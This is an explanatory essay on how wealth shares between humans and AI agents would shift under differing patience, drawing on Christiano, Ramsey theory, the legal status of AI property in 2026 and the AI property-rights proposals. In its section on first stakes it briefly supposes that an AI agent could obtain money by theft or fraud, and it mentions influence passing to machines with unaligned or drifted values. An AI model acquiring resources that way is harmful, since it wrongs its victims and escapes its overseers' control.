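# How the wealth of AI agents and humans would grow when they differ in patience

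## The question, its terms and the arithmetic of shares

When two groups save different fractions of their income, the group that saves the larger fraction adds to its wealth faster, so its share of the total rises. The other group's share falls, even if it also grows richer every year and nothing is taken from it. Economists have long studied this process among people who differ in patience. It would work the same way between humans and AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own to pursue goals over time, if such systems came to own or control property. Humans could then end up with almost none of the world's wealth, even if their own wealth grew every year and none of it was stolen.

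That outcome depends on several premises, any of which could fail. AI agents must be able to own property, and they must save more than humans do or invest better. Returns must stay high as savings accumulate, and courts and governments must keep honouring property claims, including those of humans. The arithmetic connecting these premises is short, but the numbers that go into it are hard to determine.

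### Terms

Equitable Growth's *Exploding wealth inequality in the United States* defines wealth in the usual way, as all the assets people own, such as homes, pension savings and bank accounts, minus all their debts. The return, r, is the yearly income per unit of wealth after depreciation. A machine worth 100 that earns 12 a year and loses 4 in value has a return of 8%. The saving rate is the share of income that an owner does not consume.

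Consumption here means whatever an agent spends on its goals instead of on earning more, a broader definition than usual so that it covers AI agents. For a human, it includes food, rent and holidays. For an AI agent, it could be computing time that serves a final goal, whereas processors bought to earn more income are an investment. AI-held resources are wealth that an AI agent legally owns, or whose use it controls in practice for its own goals. A program that invests a pension fund's money on behalf of the pensioners therefore holds none of it.

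Time preference is the yearly rate at which an agent discounts satisfaction solely because it comes later. An agent with no time preference values a given satisfaction equally whether it comes today or in a century. Low time preference, or patience, is one reason to save, but an agent may also save because it has little use for more consumption now.

A group's absolute wealth is the amount it holds, and its wealth share is that amount divided by total wealth. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, if human wealth doubles from 99 to 198 while AI-held wealth grows from 1 to 198, the human share falls from 99% to 50%.

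### What makes wealth grow

An owner's wealth earns a return, shrinks when the owner consumes, and rises when the owner adds wages or receives transfers. Dividing each amount by the wealth itself gives the growth rate:

growth of wealth = return − consumption/wealth + (wages and transfers)/wealth

Taxes and gifts to others count as negative transfers. The equation is bookkeeping, so it holds for any owner with any motives. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (Blanchet, 2022) uses a similar equation to study American wealth since 1962. Blanchet measures every amount relative to average national income, which means subtracting the economy's growth rate from the return, and adds random shocks because people with equal wealth do not have equal luck. Blanchet estimates that all three terms of the equation contributed to the rise in the top 1%'s share since the 1980s, mainly through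 higher saving at the top, then higher returns there, and then more unequal labour incomes.

The wage term is easy to underrate. Suppose the world's wealth equals five years of income, with 30% of income going to owners as returns and 70% to workers as wages. The return is then 6% (30 divided by 500), and wages equal 14% of wealth. Suppose also that humans own nearly everything and save a tenth of their total income. They consume 18% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 6 + 14 − 18, or 2%. An AI agent whose only income is returns must save a third of it to keep pace with them. If it saves everything, its wealth grows at 6%, four percentage points faster than humans' wealth.

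If machines do all the work and the same stock of wealth yields the same output, all income goes to owners and the return is 20%. The wealth of humans who save a tenth of their income still grows at 2%, but the wealth of the AI agent that saves everything now grows at 20%. The gap widens from 4 percentage points to 18, although nobody's patience has changed, because humans no longer have the wages that let people who save little keep up. Returns might not stay that high, since saving can itself push them down. An AI agent that could keep wages of its own would grow its wealth even faster in its early years, because wages add a lot to the growth rate of any owner who starts with little.

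### The share rule

Call AI-held wealth A and human-held wealth H. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of its top minus that of its bottom, so A/H grows at the rate

Δg = growth rate of A − growth rate of H

which is the growth gap. If the gap stays constant, the ratio after t years is its starting value multiplied by e^(Δg × t), and the AI agents' share of all wealth is A/(A + H).

Suppose AI agents start with 1% of wealth, so the ratio of their wealth to human wealth is 1 to 99. That ratio has to grow 99-fold before the two groups are equal, and 99-fold again before AI agents hold 99%. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing it by the gap gives the length of each stage, which is 92 years for a gap of 0.05 and 29 years for a gap of 0.16.

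| Growth gap | Years until AI agents hold half | Until they hold 90% | Until they hold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 460 | 679 | 919 |
| 2 points | 230 | 340 | 460 |
| 5 points | 92 | 136 | 184 |
| 16 points | 29 | 42 | 57 |

These rates compound continuously. With yearly compounding, growth of 10% against 5% would bring equality after 99 years instead of 92.

The AI agents' share of wealth follows an S-shaped path. With a five-point gap, it rises by only 0.05 percentage points in the first year, but by about 1.25 points a year when it passes 50%. The share takes 92 years to grow from 1% to 50%, and the first 48 of those years only bring it to 10%, so for about half of that time the shift would look minor in national accounts.

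The starting share matters less than one might expect. AI agents that begin with 0.1% of wealth instead of 1% reach half only 46 years later at a five-point gap, and 14 years later at a sixteen-point gap. How long the gap lasts matters a great deal, because the ratio of AI to human wealth depends on the sum of the yearly gaps. The gaps must add up to about 460 points for AI agents to go from 1% to half. A five-point gap that closes after twenty years raises their share from 1% to 2.7%, where it stays.

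The rule depends on the gap between the two growth rates, not on their absolute levels. Growth of 7% against 2% changes the shares exactly as growth of 35% against 30% does. In the first case, human wealth would be about 40 times its starting level when the human share fell to 1%. Much faster growth is possible if machines come to do most work. Christiano's *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014) predicts that growth rates will rise at least tenfold, until resource constraints slow growth. From a world growth rate of about 3% a year, that means 30% or more. If the return is 30%, AI agents reinvest all of it and humans reinvest a little under half, then human wealth grows at 14%, doubling every five years, and the gap is 16 points. Humans have about 56 times their original wealth and half of the total after 29 years, and about 3,100 times their original wealth and 1% of the total after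 57 years.

If AI agents' only income is the return on their wealth, and both groups earn the same return r, AI-held wealth cannot grow faster than r. The gap between the two growth rates therefore cannot exceed r minus the growth rate of human wealth. At a return of 5%, the gap can reach five percentage points only if human wealth does not grow. Human wealth can grow quickly while its share of the total falls quickly only if returns are very high.

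The wealth of some groups of humans already grows about five percentage points a year faster than that of others. Fortune (2026) reports UBS figures showing that the combined wealth of people worth between $5 million and $100 million has grown by 8.7% a year after inflation since 2000, against 4% for ordinary millionaires. At those rates, the ratio between the two groups' wealth triples in 25 years. A chart in The Guardian's *Wealth growth has been strongest for the world’s ultra rich* (2025) shows growth of 8.51% a year over three decades for the fifty richest people and between 2% and 4% for the poorest half of the world.

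Shares have moved much less than these gaps suggest. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest 0.001% of people held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and hold just over 6% today. By the share rule, their wealth grew roughly one and a half percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. The poorest half own only 2% of all wealth, so outgrowing them barely raises the share of the very richest. To gain share, the very richest have to outgrow the merely rich, whose fortunes have been growing too. The poorest half also gained in absolute terms over the same period, so the puzzle already exists in a modest form.

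Figures for wealth brackets also combine the growth of members' fortunes with the arrival of new members, who bring whole fortunes with them. *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023) separates these effects. One term is the average wealth growth, relative to the economy, of people who were in the top group at the start, and another covers people who enter and leave it. The simple share rule describes only the first. Humans and AI agents don't change groups, but wealth can still pass between them, for instance when a developer endows a new agent or a person leaves an estate to one. These count as transfers in the growth equation, and enough of them could outweigh any difference in saving.

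### Christiano's model of capital accumulation

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to AI in a blog post of 14 May 2014, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*. He begins with a model he describes as naïve and empirically untenable, then asks whether machine intelligence could make it true.

The model assumes that the resources of one period produce most of the resources of the next, and that whoever controls resources now also controls what they produce. Christiano speaks of values, rather than people, controlling resources, because one person may serve several values and many people may serve the same one. These values include self-interest as well as grander ideals.

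Some agents care mostly about the future, so they invest their resources instead of using them up. If every agent did this, the world's resources would grow and each agent's share would stay the same. But some agents don't invest everything, so their share falls until extremely patient agents control the great majority of resources. After that, the distribution stops changing. Agents who then received a windfall of 1% of the world's resources would keep that share for a very long time, provided they were as patient as those who hold the rest.

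The model sets wages and transfers to zero and gives every owner the same return, so only differences in consumption can make one group's wealth grow faster than another's. Shares of wealth freeze only if those differences disappear. A growth gap of 0.1 percentage points a year would still raise a group's share from 1% to 50%, but it would take about 4,600 years.

History does not look like this. Saving rates are nowhere near 100%, and Christiano judges that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had a small, or at least unpredictable, effect on today's world. Christiano's main explanation is that people are the world's most important resource, and today's owners cannot own the next generation of people. Christiano draws four consequences from this, then asks what would happen to each if cheap machine intelligence pushed human wages below subsistence. In that world, the valuable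 resources are machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which the people or machines that produce them can keep.

Parents pass on their values imperfectly. If 1% of people share a set of values today, a very different fraction may share it in the next generation, because human nature and the accidents of individual lives also shape values. The owners or predecessors of a machine intelligence can "probably, eventually" determine its values directly, and then 1% of today's machines can ensure that 1% of tomorrow's share their values. This depends on developers being able to set a machine's values reliably. If they cannot, they would face the same drift that parents do, or would pass influence to machines with values that nobody chose.

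The second consequence concerns wages. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to workers, and Christiano infers that such an owner's influence decays. For wealth shares, that follows only if workers invest most of what they earn. In the numerical example above, workers and owners together consumed nine tenths of their income, and an owner who saved everything gained on them by four points a year despite receiving no wages. The argument works better for influence in a broad sense that includes influence over what people do with their labour.

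With machine intelligence the difficulty disappears, since the owner of 1% of all resources also owns about 1% of the machines that do the work and collects their earnings. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a similar mechanism. In the model, automation moves labour income from workers to those who control AI systems, and each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology is invented. Households that expect this have a reason to accumulate wealth beforehand. When the allocation is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when households do not compete for a share. The prospect of automation could therefore change how much humans save before any AI agent owns anything, so human saving is not a fixed input to the share rule.

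Christiano's third reason for the model's failure is that large fortunes attract taxation and confiscation. The proposed reversal is that machine intelligences that are as persuasive as humans, and seem as sympathetic, may win political representation in at least some states, and a group with proportional political weight has no particular reason to expect redistribution against it. This is the most speculative of the four reversals because it is a forecast about governments rather than technology. Human owners also risk expropriation, and their political weight might shrink along with their wealth.

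The last reason is death. An owner who may die has to find managers or heirs, who never share the owner's values exactly, so each handover shifts control a little. A machine intelligence could appoint a successor with precisely its own values, or continue to manage the wealth itself, as the original or as copies, once technology had become stable enough that old managers were at no great disadvantage.

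Christiano also considers the objection that random events prevent owners from keeping everything they produce. If the losses destroy wealth, they lower the growth rate but leave the shares unchanged. For example, a world that grows 2% a year and loses 1% of its stock grows at 1%. This assumes that the losses strike all owners alike; losses that fell mainly on one group would change the gap between the groups' growth rates. If somebody else picks up what an owner loses, being in a position to pick it up is itself valuable. In a world of machines, the owner of a given share of resources can own the same share of the machines that pick up what others lose.

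Christiano calls the resulting "crystallization of influence" plausible though very far from certain, and adds that the transition could also shift influence, perhaps in large part to machines with alien values. If all owners are equally patient, the division of wealth at the time of the transition persists, so a group that enters with 1% keeps 1%. A more patient group's share grows from almost any starting point, and shares stabilize only once the less patient own very little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that without strong redistribution, nearly everything eventually belongs to those among the initially wealthiest, or their heirs, who save most and invest for long-run returns. Humans could belong to that group, because a human fortune that reinvested everything at the same return as the most patient AI agent would never shrink relative to the agent's.

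## What it takes for an AI agent to hold resources

The share rule compares the wealth of two groups, so applying it requires deciding which group each fortune belongs to. This can be unclear when software handles the money. Software already trades stocks and pays bills, but the money normally belongs to a person or a company, and people decide how much of it to spend. An AI agent's patience changes the division of wealth only if it changes how much somebody consumes.

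### Whose patience sets the saving rate

If an AI agent legally owned property, as people and corporations do, it would choose for itself how much income to reinvest. Its own time preference and how much use it had for consumption now would then determine its saving rate.

An agent can also control wealth without owning it. A company's rules may oblige it to follow a program's decisions, a human trustee may always do what a program recommends, and a cryptocurrency wallet will make payments for anyone who has its private key, the secret number that authorises them. Here too the agent's patience sets the saving rate, but only until somebody intervenes, such as a shareholder who can demand dividends or a technician who can switch off the server. An agent that expects to lose control of the money soon has a reason to spend it now, however patient it is.

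When an AI system manages money for a human's goals, as pension-fund software does, the human's patience determines how much is saved. A skilled manager can raise its clients' returns, and a persuasive one might get them to save more, but the wealth still belongs to the clients.

A firm that is run by AI agents and reinvests all its profits looks like an extremely patient owner. But if it has human shareholders, they can sell some of their shares to consume more, so their wealth grows only as fast as their own patience allows. If it has no shareholders, nobody can take anything out, and the saving rate is set by the firm's payout rule, which need not reflect anyone's time preference. Firms with a rule of reinvesting everything would outgrow other firms even if none of the AI systems running them cared about the future. Their wealth is AI-held if those systems can decide what it is ultimately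 used for.

If replacing the AI agent with an equally skilled but less patient one would reduce saving, the original agent's patience was setting the saving rate.

Suppose a human founder sets up a trust with an AI trustee, and the deed requires the trustee to reinvest all income forever. Because the deed forbids spending, the trust would save the same amount however patient the trustee or living humans were. Even centuries later, the saving rate would reflect what the founder wanted when signing the deed. The trust is therefore not AI-held, although it accumulates wealth exactly as an agent with no time preference and no wish to consume would. Calling it human-held would also be misleading, because no living human can ever spend the money. It is best to count such a trust as a third kind of owner, which gains wealth share from humans and from any AI agent that consumes.

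That answer depends on how much discretion the deed gives the trustee. If the trustee may buy computers as an investment and then use them for its own projects, an AI now holds part of the fund. Even a trustee with little discretion decides which firms get capital and how to vote the trust's stock, and wealth shares do not measure that kind of power.

### The law in late 2026

US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes them as the property of the companies that create them, whose leaders make essentially all decisions about them. Anything an agent earns therefore belongs to someone else. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the author of a copyrighted work must be human, partly because copyright belongs first to the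 author and a machine cannot own property.

Some US states have passed laws to keep AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022, forbidding personhood for AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars every governmental entity from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it. The Code defines legal personhood to include the rights of persons other than individuals, so the state could not give an AI system a corporation's status either.

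AI Frontiers counts four bans, adding North Dakota and Tennessee. But according to Liebman, North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's bill, tracked by FastDemocracy (2025), became law in April 2026. It also uses a definition, excluding AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code. A definition governs how to read existing statutes, and may leave courts and later lawmakers more room than a ban does.

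More bills are pending. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The newest bills are more specific about property. AI Frontiers describes bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would bar AI systems from owning property and holding corporate office, among other things.

The enacted laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers points out that the laws do not address whether a corporation, which is a legal person, can be run by agents that are not persons. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued for years that American law already allows something close to this through the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can write its internal rules almost as they like. A founder can set up an LLC, adopt rules under which it must do what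 a program decides, and then withdraw. Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that software can make contracts, own property, sue and be sued through such a company. No human controls the company, which is the legal owner of the property.

It is uncertain whether courts would accept this. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers critics who expect judges to find some way to prevent it. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, secretary of state of Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because the state's rules require human involvement at several points, Government Technology reported. That doubt concerns starting a company, not taking over one that a human has founded. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) cite an earlier essay arguing that the law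 of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company alone.

Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, want Delaware to test a new kind of entity called the artificial intelligence company. It could hold property and take on obligations entirely through an AI agent's decisions, according to The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*. The agent would have little chance to build a fortune of its own. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the company would have a single owner, called its member, which must be an entity organised under Delaware law and must be able to terminate the agent. The test programme would also end after 30 months. Over that time, a growth gap of five percentage points a year would raise the ratio of one group's wealth to another's by only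 13%.

A bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in May 2026 would create a "non-human corporation" that can hold assets and need not have any shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). Without shareholders, nobody would have an ordinary claim to the profits, so this comes close to a fund that an AI agent could build up for its own purposes. But even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate. Experts cited in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called the plan an unprecedented leap into the void.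 The bill had not become law by late September.

### How an agent could get a first stake

Gifts are probably the easiest way for an AI agent to acquire resources. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the developer Andy Ayrey had built. The chatbot could not legally own the money, so whether it held any resources depended on who could move the coins and for whose purposes. A donor who wanted a firmer arrangement would need to give the money to a company or a trustee.

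An agent could also steal money or obtain it by fraud. The victims would keep their legal claim to it, so the agent would hold the money only until somebody traced and recovered it. AI Frontiers warns that legal rights might help a rogue AI grow rich, but adds that a powerful enough one might do so without any legal status.

Wages would bring in far more if agents could keep them. In the example from the previous section, the world's wealth equals five years of income and the return is 6%. If agents there saved wages worth 1% of world income each year, they would own 1% of the world's wealth in about five years. But they can save only what remains after paying for computing. If anyone can run another copy of an agent, competition pushes its wage towards the cost of running it, and most of the income goes to the owners of the computers.

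An agent might also start with equity in itself, meaning a right to some of its own future earnings. This would change the wealth figures before the agent had saved anything. When a company owns an AI system, the system's value is part of the company's share price and therefore of its shareholders' wealth. If the system came to own itself, the shareholders would lose that value. Whether AI-held wealth rose by the same amount would depend on whether wealth statistics counted the agent's ability to earn, since they leave out people's ability to earn wages.

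Under the share rule, the size of the first stake matters less than these differences suggest. Suppose the world's wealth is $500 trillion and AI-held wealth grows 16 percentage points a year faster than human wealth. Starting with $50,000, AI-held wealth would match human wealth after 144 years. Starting with $50 billion, a million times more, it would do so after 58. Any first stake eventually catches up if the growth gap is positive, but if the gap is negative, the AI agents' share falls however much they start with.

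Very small fortunes are an exception, because some costs are fixed. An agent that earns 20% a year on $50,000 makes $10,000. If its server costs $12,000 a year, it will go broke, while an agent with $100,000 and the same server will grow richer at the same rate of return. A single bad investment can also wipe out a small fund more easily.

### What the property-rights proposals would give AIs

Several writers want the law to let AIs own things, mainly because they think it would make conflict with humans less likely. Salib and Goldstein would give advanced AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They argue for contract rights first, and then for property rights because a bargain is worthless to an agent that cannot keep what it receives. In one example, humans promise an AI computing power to use for its own goals in exchange for a cure for a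 deadly cancer. They also consider imposing legal duties directly on AIs.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Guive Assadi goes further on wages, proposing that AIs should be free to refuse work, earn wages and own anything a human can, including stocks, bonds and land. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. The proposal covers only AIs with fairly consistent goals across different situations, which in Assadi's view excludes models such as Claude 4.5 Opus. This restriction also makes sense for studying saving, because a system without lasting goals has no stable time preference. Humans would no longer own the AIs themselves but would keep all their other property, including land and the companies that make AIs or supply computing power. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to keep hiring humans, whereas Assadi's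 proposal allows for humans who live entirely on income from property.

In Christiano's model, the owners of resources also own the machines that do the work. If the machines owned themselves instead, their earnings would be wages that they could save, so AI agents would have the advantage that wages give humans today.

### Who would pay to build them

Training an advanced AI is expensive, and a company that could not collect the AI's earnings would seem to have no reason to train one. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, has asked whether proposing property rights for AIs is therefore a disguised way of proposing a pause in AI development.

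Assadi first replies that a company could train AIs that choose to hand over their wages. *The case for AI property rights* counts this as an advantage, because only developers who had solved alignment (getting AIs to pursue the goals their makers intend) could expect to be repaid. The rights would then pause development only if alignment proved hard. Filan objects that property rights would be of little use if developers could align AIs this well. Assadi agrees that they would be pointless if alignment were guaranteed forever, but expects the values of AIs to drift as developers make and copy new generations.

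This reply implies, oddly, that AIs would accumulate wealth for themselves only if their makers had failed to align them or their values had later drifted. An AI that willingly passes its wages to humans is in effect managing money for them, even if it legally owns the money.

Assadi also suggests a compromise in which the maker gets partial equity in the AI, a share of its earnings below 100%. The share the maker needs depends on how productive the AI is. If training costs $1 billion and the maker gets half of the AI's earnings after running costs, those earnings must total $2 billion over the AI's life for the maker to break even, ignoring interest. With a tenth, they must total $10 billion. Many AIs would therefore go unbuilt if the maker's share were low, but a high share would leave agents little to save.

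The effect on wealth shares can be large. Suppose a world has wealth of 500 and yearly income of 100, and AI agents do all the work and earn 70 after running costs. The agents start with 1% of wealth and save all the income they keep. Humans save a tenth of their income, which includes what the agents' makers receive. The return on wealth stays at 6% and total AI wages stay at 70.

| Makers' share of AI wages | Years until AI agents hold half of all wealth |
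|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Half | 11 |
| 90% | 35 |
| All | 98 |

Human wealth grows in every row, and the AI agents are equally patient in all of them. The crossover date depends mostly on who receives the wages. The crossover would probably come later than the figures show, because competition between AI copies could push their wages well below 70.

Assadi gave a third answer in the interview, comparing the cost of training to a signing bonus, but conceded that it fails. Assadi estimated that training accounts for about half of a model's lifetime cost, and no employer pays a bonus on that scale. Filan considered whether people might build such AIs because everyone would gain from trading with them. But one company would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefits, so a government might have to pay. It could lend the money and have the AI repay it from its wages. Unlike permanent equity,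 a loan would only delay the agent's saving, because the agent would keep everything it earned after repaying the debt.

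## Time preference and how much an agent chooses to save

In the examples so far, each owner had a fixed saving rate. An agent that controls its own wealth chooses that rate, and economists have a standard theory of the choice. Frank Ramsey started this theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), where he asked how much of its income a nation should save if it will last forever. The same mathematics applies to a single owner that expects to last.

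The theory describes an agent by two numbers, its time preference ρ (rho) and its satiation θ (theta). Satiation is how fast extra consumption loses value. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about θ%. With θ = 1, an agent that consumes twice as much values an extra unit half as much. With θ = 2, it values the unit a quarter as much, and with θ = 0, an extra unit is always worth the same.

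### The saving rule

Suppose an agent lives entirely off its wealth and earns a constant return r. If it consumes one unit less today, it can consume 1 + r units more next year, but it discounts next year's satisfaction by ρ. As long as waiting still pays, the agent should postpone more consumption. Doing so makes a unit scarcer and more valuable today, and more plentiful and less valuable next year, until the agent no longer gains from shifting consumption either way. At that point, the value of an extra unit falls by r − ρ a year, which exactly cancels the net reward for waiting. Each 1% of growth in consumption lowers that value by θ%, so consumption must grow at the rate

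growth = (r − ρ)/θ

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. It fixes how fast consumption grows but not where it starts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) points out. The starting level follows from a second condition. If wealth grew more slowly than consumption, the agent would eventually run out. If wealth grew faster, the agent would pile up resources that it never used, and it could have consumed more in every year. Wealth must therefore grow at the same rate as consumption. Since wealth grows by the return minus whatever the agent consumes,

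consumption/wealth = r − (r − ρ)/θ

and the saving rate, which is growth divided by the return, is (r − ρ)/(θ × r). Acemoglu (2009), in *Economic Growth Lecture 8*, derives the same result for a whole economy with a constant return, with an extra term for population growth.

At a return of 5%, for instance, an agent with ρ = 1% and θ = 2 consumes 3% of its wealth each year. It saves 40% of its income, so its wealth grows by 2% a year.

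An owner who also earns wages follows the same rule for consumption growth, but counts the present value of future wages as part of its wealth when deciding how much to consume. People who start to expect automation to end their wages would therefore cut their consumption at once, even though they are no more patient than before.

### Why the more patient agent can save less

An agent with no time preference (ρ = 0) saves a fraction 1/θ of its income whatever the return, so an agent with θ = 2 consumes half its income forever. It doesn't save more because it will be far richer in a century than it is today, and an extra unit of consumption will then add little to its utility.

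In Ramsey's example, a family with an income of £500 a year and no time preference should save about £300 and live on £200. The example assumes a highest attainable level of satisfaction, which Ramsey called "Bliss". He admitted that such saving rates were far above what anyone would normally suggest. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, cites estimates that θ is 1.5 or less, which would mean saving at least two thirds of income. Arrow considered this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation, and tentatively settled on a time preference of about 1% for public decisions. His objection is about what one may ask of people, so it does not rule out an AI agent that saves this much because it wants to.

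An agent that discounts the future more can also save more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the Ramsey rule, at a return of 5%, to the values that three economists used in disputes over climate policy. William Cline assumed no time preference and θ = 1.5, which implies a saving rate of 67%. Nicholas Stern assumed a slightly higher time preference of 0.1% but θ = 1, which implies 98%. William Nordhaus also set θ at 1 but time preference at 3%, which implies 40%.

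The effect is much stronger at the returns that full automation might bring. At a return of 30%, an agent with ρ = 0 and θ = 2 consumes half its income, and its wealth grows by 15% a year. An agent with ρ = 2% and θ = 1 consumes a fifteenth of its income, or 2% of its wealth, and its wealth grows by 28% a year. The second agent's share of their combined wealth would rise from 1% to half in 35 years, even though it is the only one that discounts the future. Its share would still grow at any discount rate below 15% a year.

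At low returns the order reverses. The two agents' wealth grows equally fast at a return of 4%, and below that the wealth of the agent without time preference grows faster. At 2%, for example, its wealth grows by 1% a year while the other's doesn't grow. A more patient agent therefore doesn't necessarily save more. Wealth shares depend on who persistently saves more "for whatever reason", as Trammell and Patel put it.

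### How the return changes the growth gap

If two owners earn the same return, the gap between their growth rates is the difference between their values of (r − ρ)/θ. If they also have the same θ, r cancels and the gap equals the difference in their time preference, ρ, divided by θ. If θ differs, the gap also depends on r, because each extra point of return raises growth by one point for an owner with θ = 1 and by half a point for an owner with θ = 2.

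| Faster-growing owner | Slower-growing owner | Gap at r = 5% | Gap at r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0, θ = 2 | ρ = 2%, θ = 2 | 1 point | 1 point |
| ρ = 1%, θ = 1 | ρ = 1%, θ = 2 | 2 points | 14.5 points |
| ρ = 2%, θ = 1 | ρ = 0, θ = 2 | 0.5 points | 13 points |

In the middle row, the faster-growing owner takes 230 years to go from 1% of total wealth to half at a return of 5%, but 32 years at a return of 30%. In the top row, the time is the same at both returns.

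The gap between two owners' saving rates can be a misleading guide to the gap between their growth rates. In the top row, the owners save 50% and 30% of their income at a return of 5%, and 50% and 47% at a return of 30%. Their saving rates are almost equal at the higher return, but their growth rates still differ by one percentage point because each point of saving adds six times as much growth.

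If automation raises returns and accumulation does not soon lower them again, differences in satiation would widen the wealth gap between AI agents and humans far more than ordinary differences in patience would. With θ = 2 for both, even a five-point difference in time preference makes their growth rates differ by only 2.5 percentage points.

The rule also makes one of the earlier examples doubtful. In that example, machines did all the work, the return was 20% and humans still saved a tenth of their income. With θ = 2, humans would choose that saving rate only if their time preference were 16% a year. With a time preference of 2%, they would save 45% of their income, and their wealth would grow by 9% a year instead of 2%. The wealth of an AI agent that reinvested everything would still grow faster than theirs, but by 11 percentage points a year instead of 18. These figures assume that people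 respond to higher returns as the theory predicts.

### What can look like time preference

Choices between sums of money reveal little about time preference. Ramsey noted that anyone who can lend at a rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, however they feel about the future. In Arrow's general formula, an agent discounts money at ρ + θ × g, where g is the growth rate of its consumption. An agent with ρ = 0, θ = 2 and consumption growing by 15% a year therefore discounts money at 30%. It would choose $100 today over $125 next year, even though it has no time preference.

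Mortality also makes owners discount the future if they don't care what happens after they die. Economists trace this analysis to a 1965 paper by Menahem Yaari. Johns Hopkins University's *The Blanchard (1985) Model of Perpetual Youth* sets out a later version by Olivier Blanchard, in which everyone has the same chance of dying each year regardless of age. With a death rate of 2% a year, people can expect to live another 50 years. They weight satisfaction at each future date by the probability of being alive then, which has the same effect as adding two percentage points to ρ.

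In Blanchard's model, the risk of death does not slow the growth of a survivor's fortune. With a death rate of 2% a year, people discount the future by two extra points. An insurer offsets this by paying each owner 2% of their wealth every year, and takes the whole fortune when the owner dies. The group's wealth grows more slowly than a survivor's because its members consume money that would otherwise have gone to heirs. With θ = 1 and no wages, a survivor's wealth grows at r − ρ and the group's at r − ρ minus the death rate. At a return of 5% and a time preference of 1%, that is 4% for the survivor and 2% for the group. The share rule uses the group's rate, so mortality can reduce humans' share of wealth even if every living human's fortune grows as fast as an AI agent's.

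The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that cares only about what it consumes while it is running. If its developer replaces it after two years on average, its death rate is 50% a year, and with θ = 1 it would run down its wealth even at a return of 30%. But if an agent has goals for the world at large, and a successor with the same goals takes over its wealth, replacement adds nothing to its discount rate.

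Humans can escape the effect of mortality in a similar way, by caring about their heirs, and growth theory often assumes that they do. Groth (2016), in *The Basic Representative Agent Model*, treats the household as a dynasty whose living members care about the satisfaction of later generations as well as their own. Many people care somewhat less about their heirs than about themselves. Ramsey kept this separate from time preference. Suppose that parents have no time preference within their own lives but give their children's satisfaction half the weight of their own, and that generations are thirty years apart. Over many generations, the dynasty then discounts the future by about 2.3% a year. Arrow finds that generations also, in effect, discount the entire future exponentially if they accept a duty to treat all later generations equally but will not sacrifice themselves completely to it.

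Lack of self-control can keep saving low even when an agent plans to save a lot. Ramsey insisted on a constant discount rate because a varying one would make successive generations disagree. If people discounted the first fifty years more steeply than later ones, those alive in 1928 would weigh satisfaction in 2050 against satisfaction in 2000 at the low rate. When 2000 arrived, the people then alive would use the high rate and consume what their ancestors had meant to leave for 2050. One person can have the same conflict with their later self, always intending to start saving next year. A human can solve this problem with a trust that forbids spending, but an AI agent would not need a trust if it could bind its own future choices.

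People can also hold one view of discounting for society and another for themselves. Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" in his paper, but he had earlier told Cambridge friends that the distant cooling of the world had almost no present value at compound interest. In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Dasgupta (2023) endorses the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. How an agent's wealth grows depends on the discount rate it acts on, which may differ from the rate it would defend in an argument.

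Uncertainty can raise or lower saving, depending on what is uncertain. A yearly chance that the world will end works like a death rate for everyone, so it adds the same amount to every owner's ρ and leaves the growth gap unchanged if θ is the same for all. A chance of losing the wealth through disaster or expropriation makes saving less rewarding. Ramsey warned that wars and earthquakes could destroy the principal as well as the interest. Uncertainty about future income can increase saving, because a cautious owner builds up a reserve.

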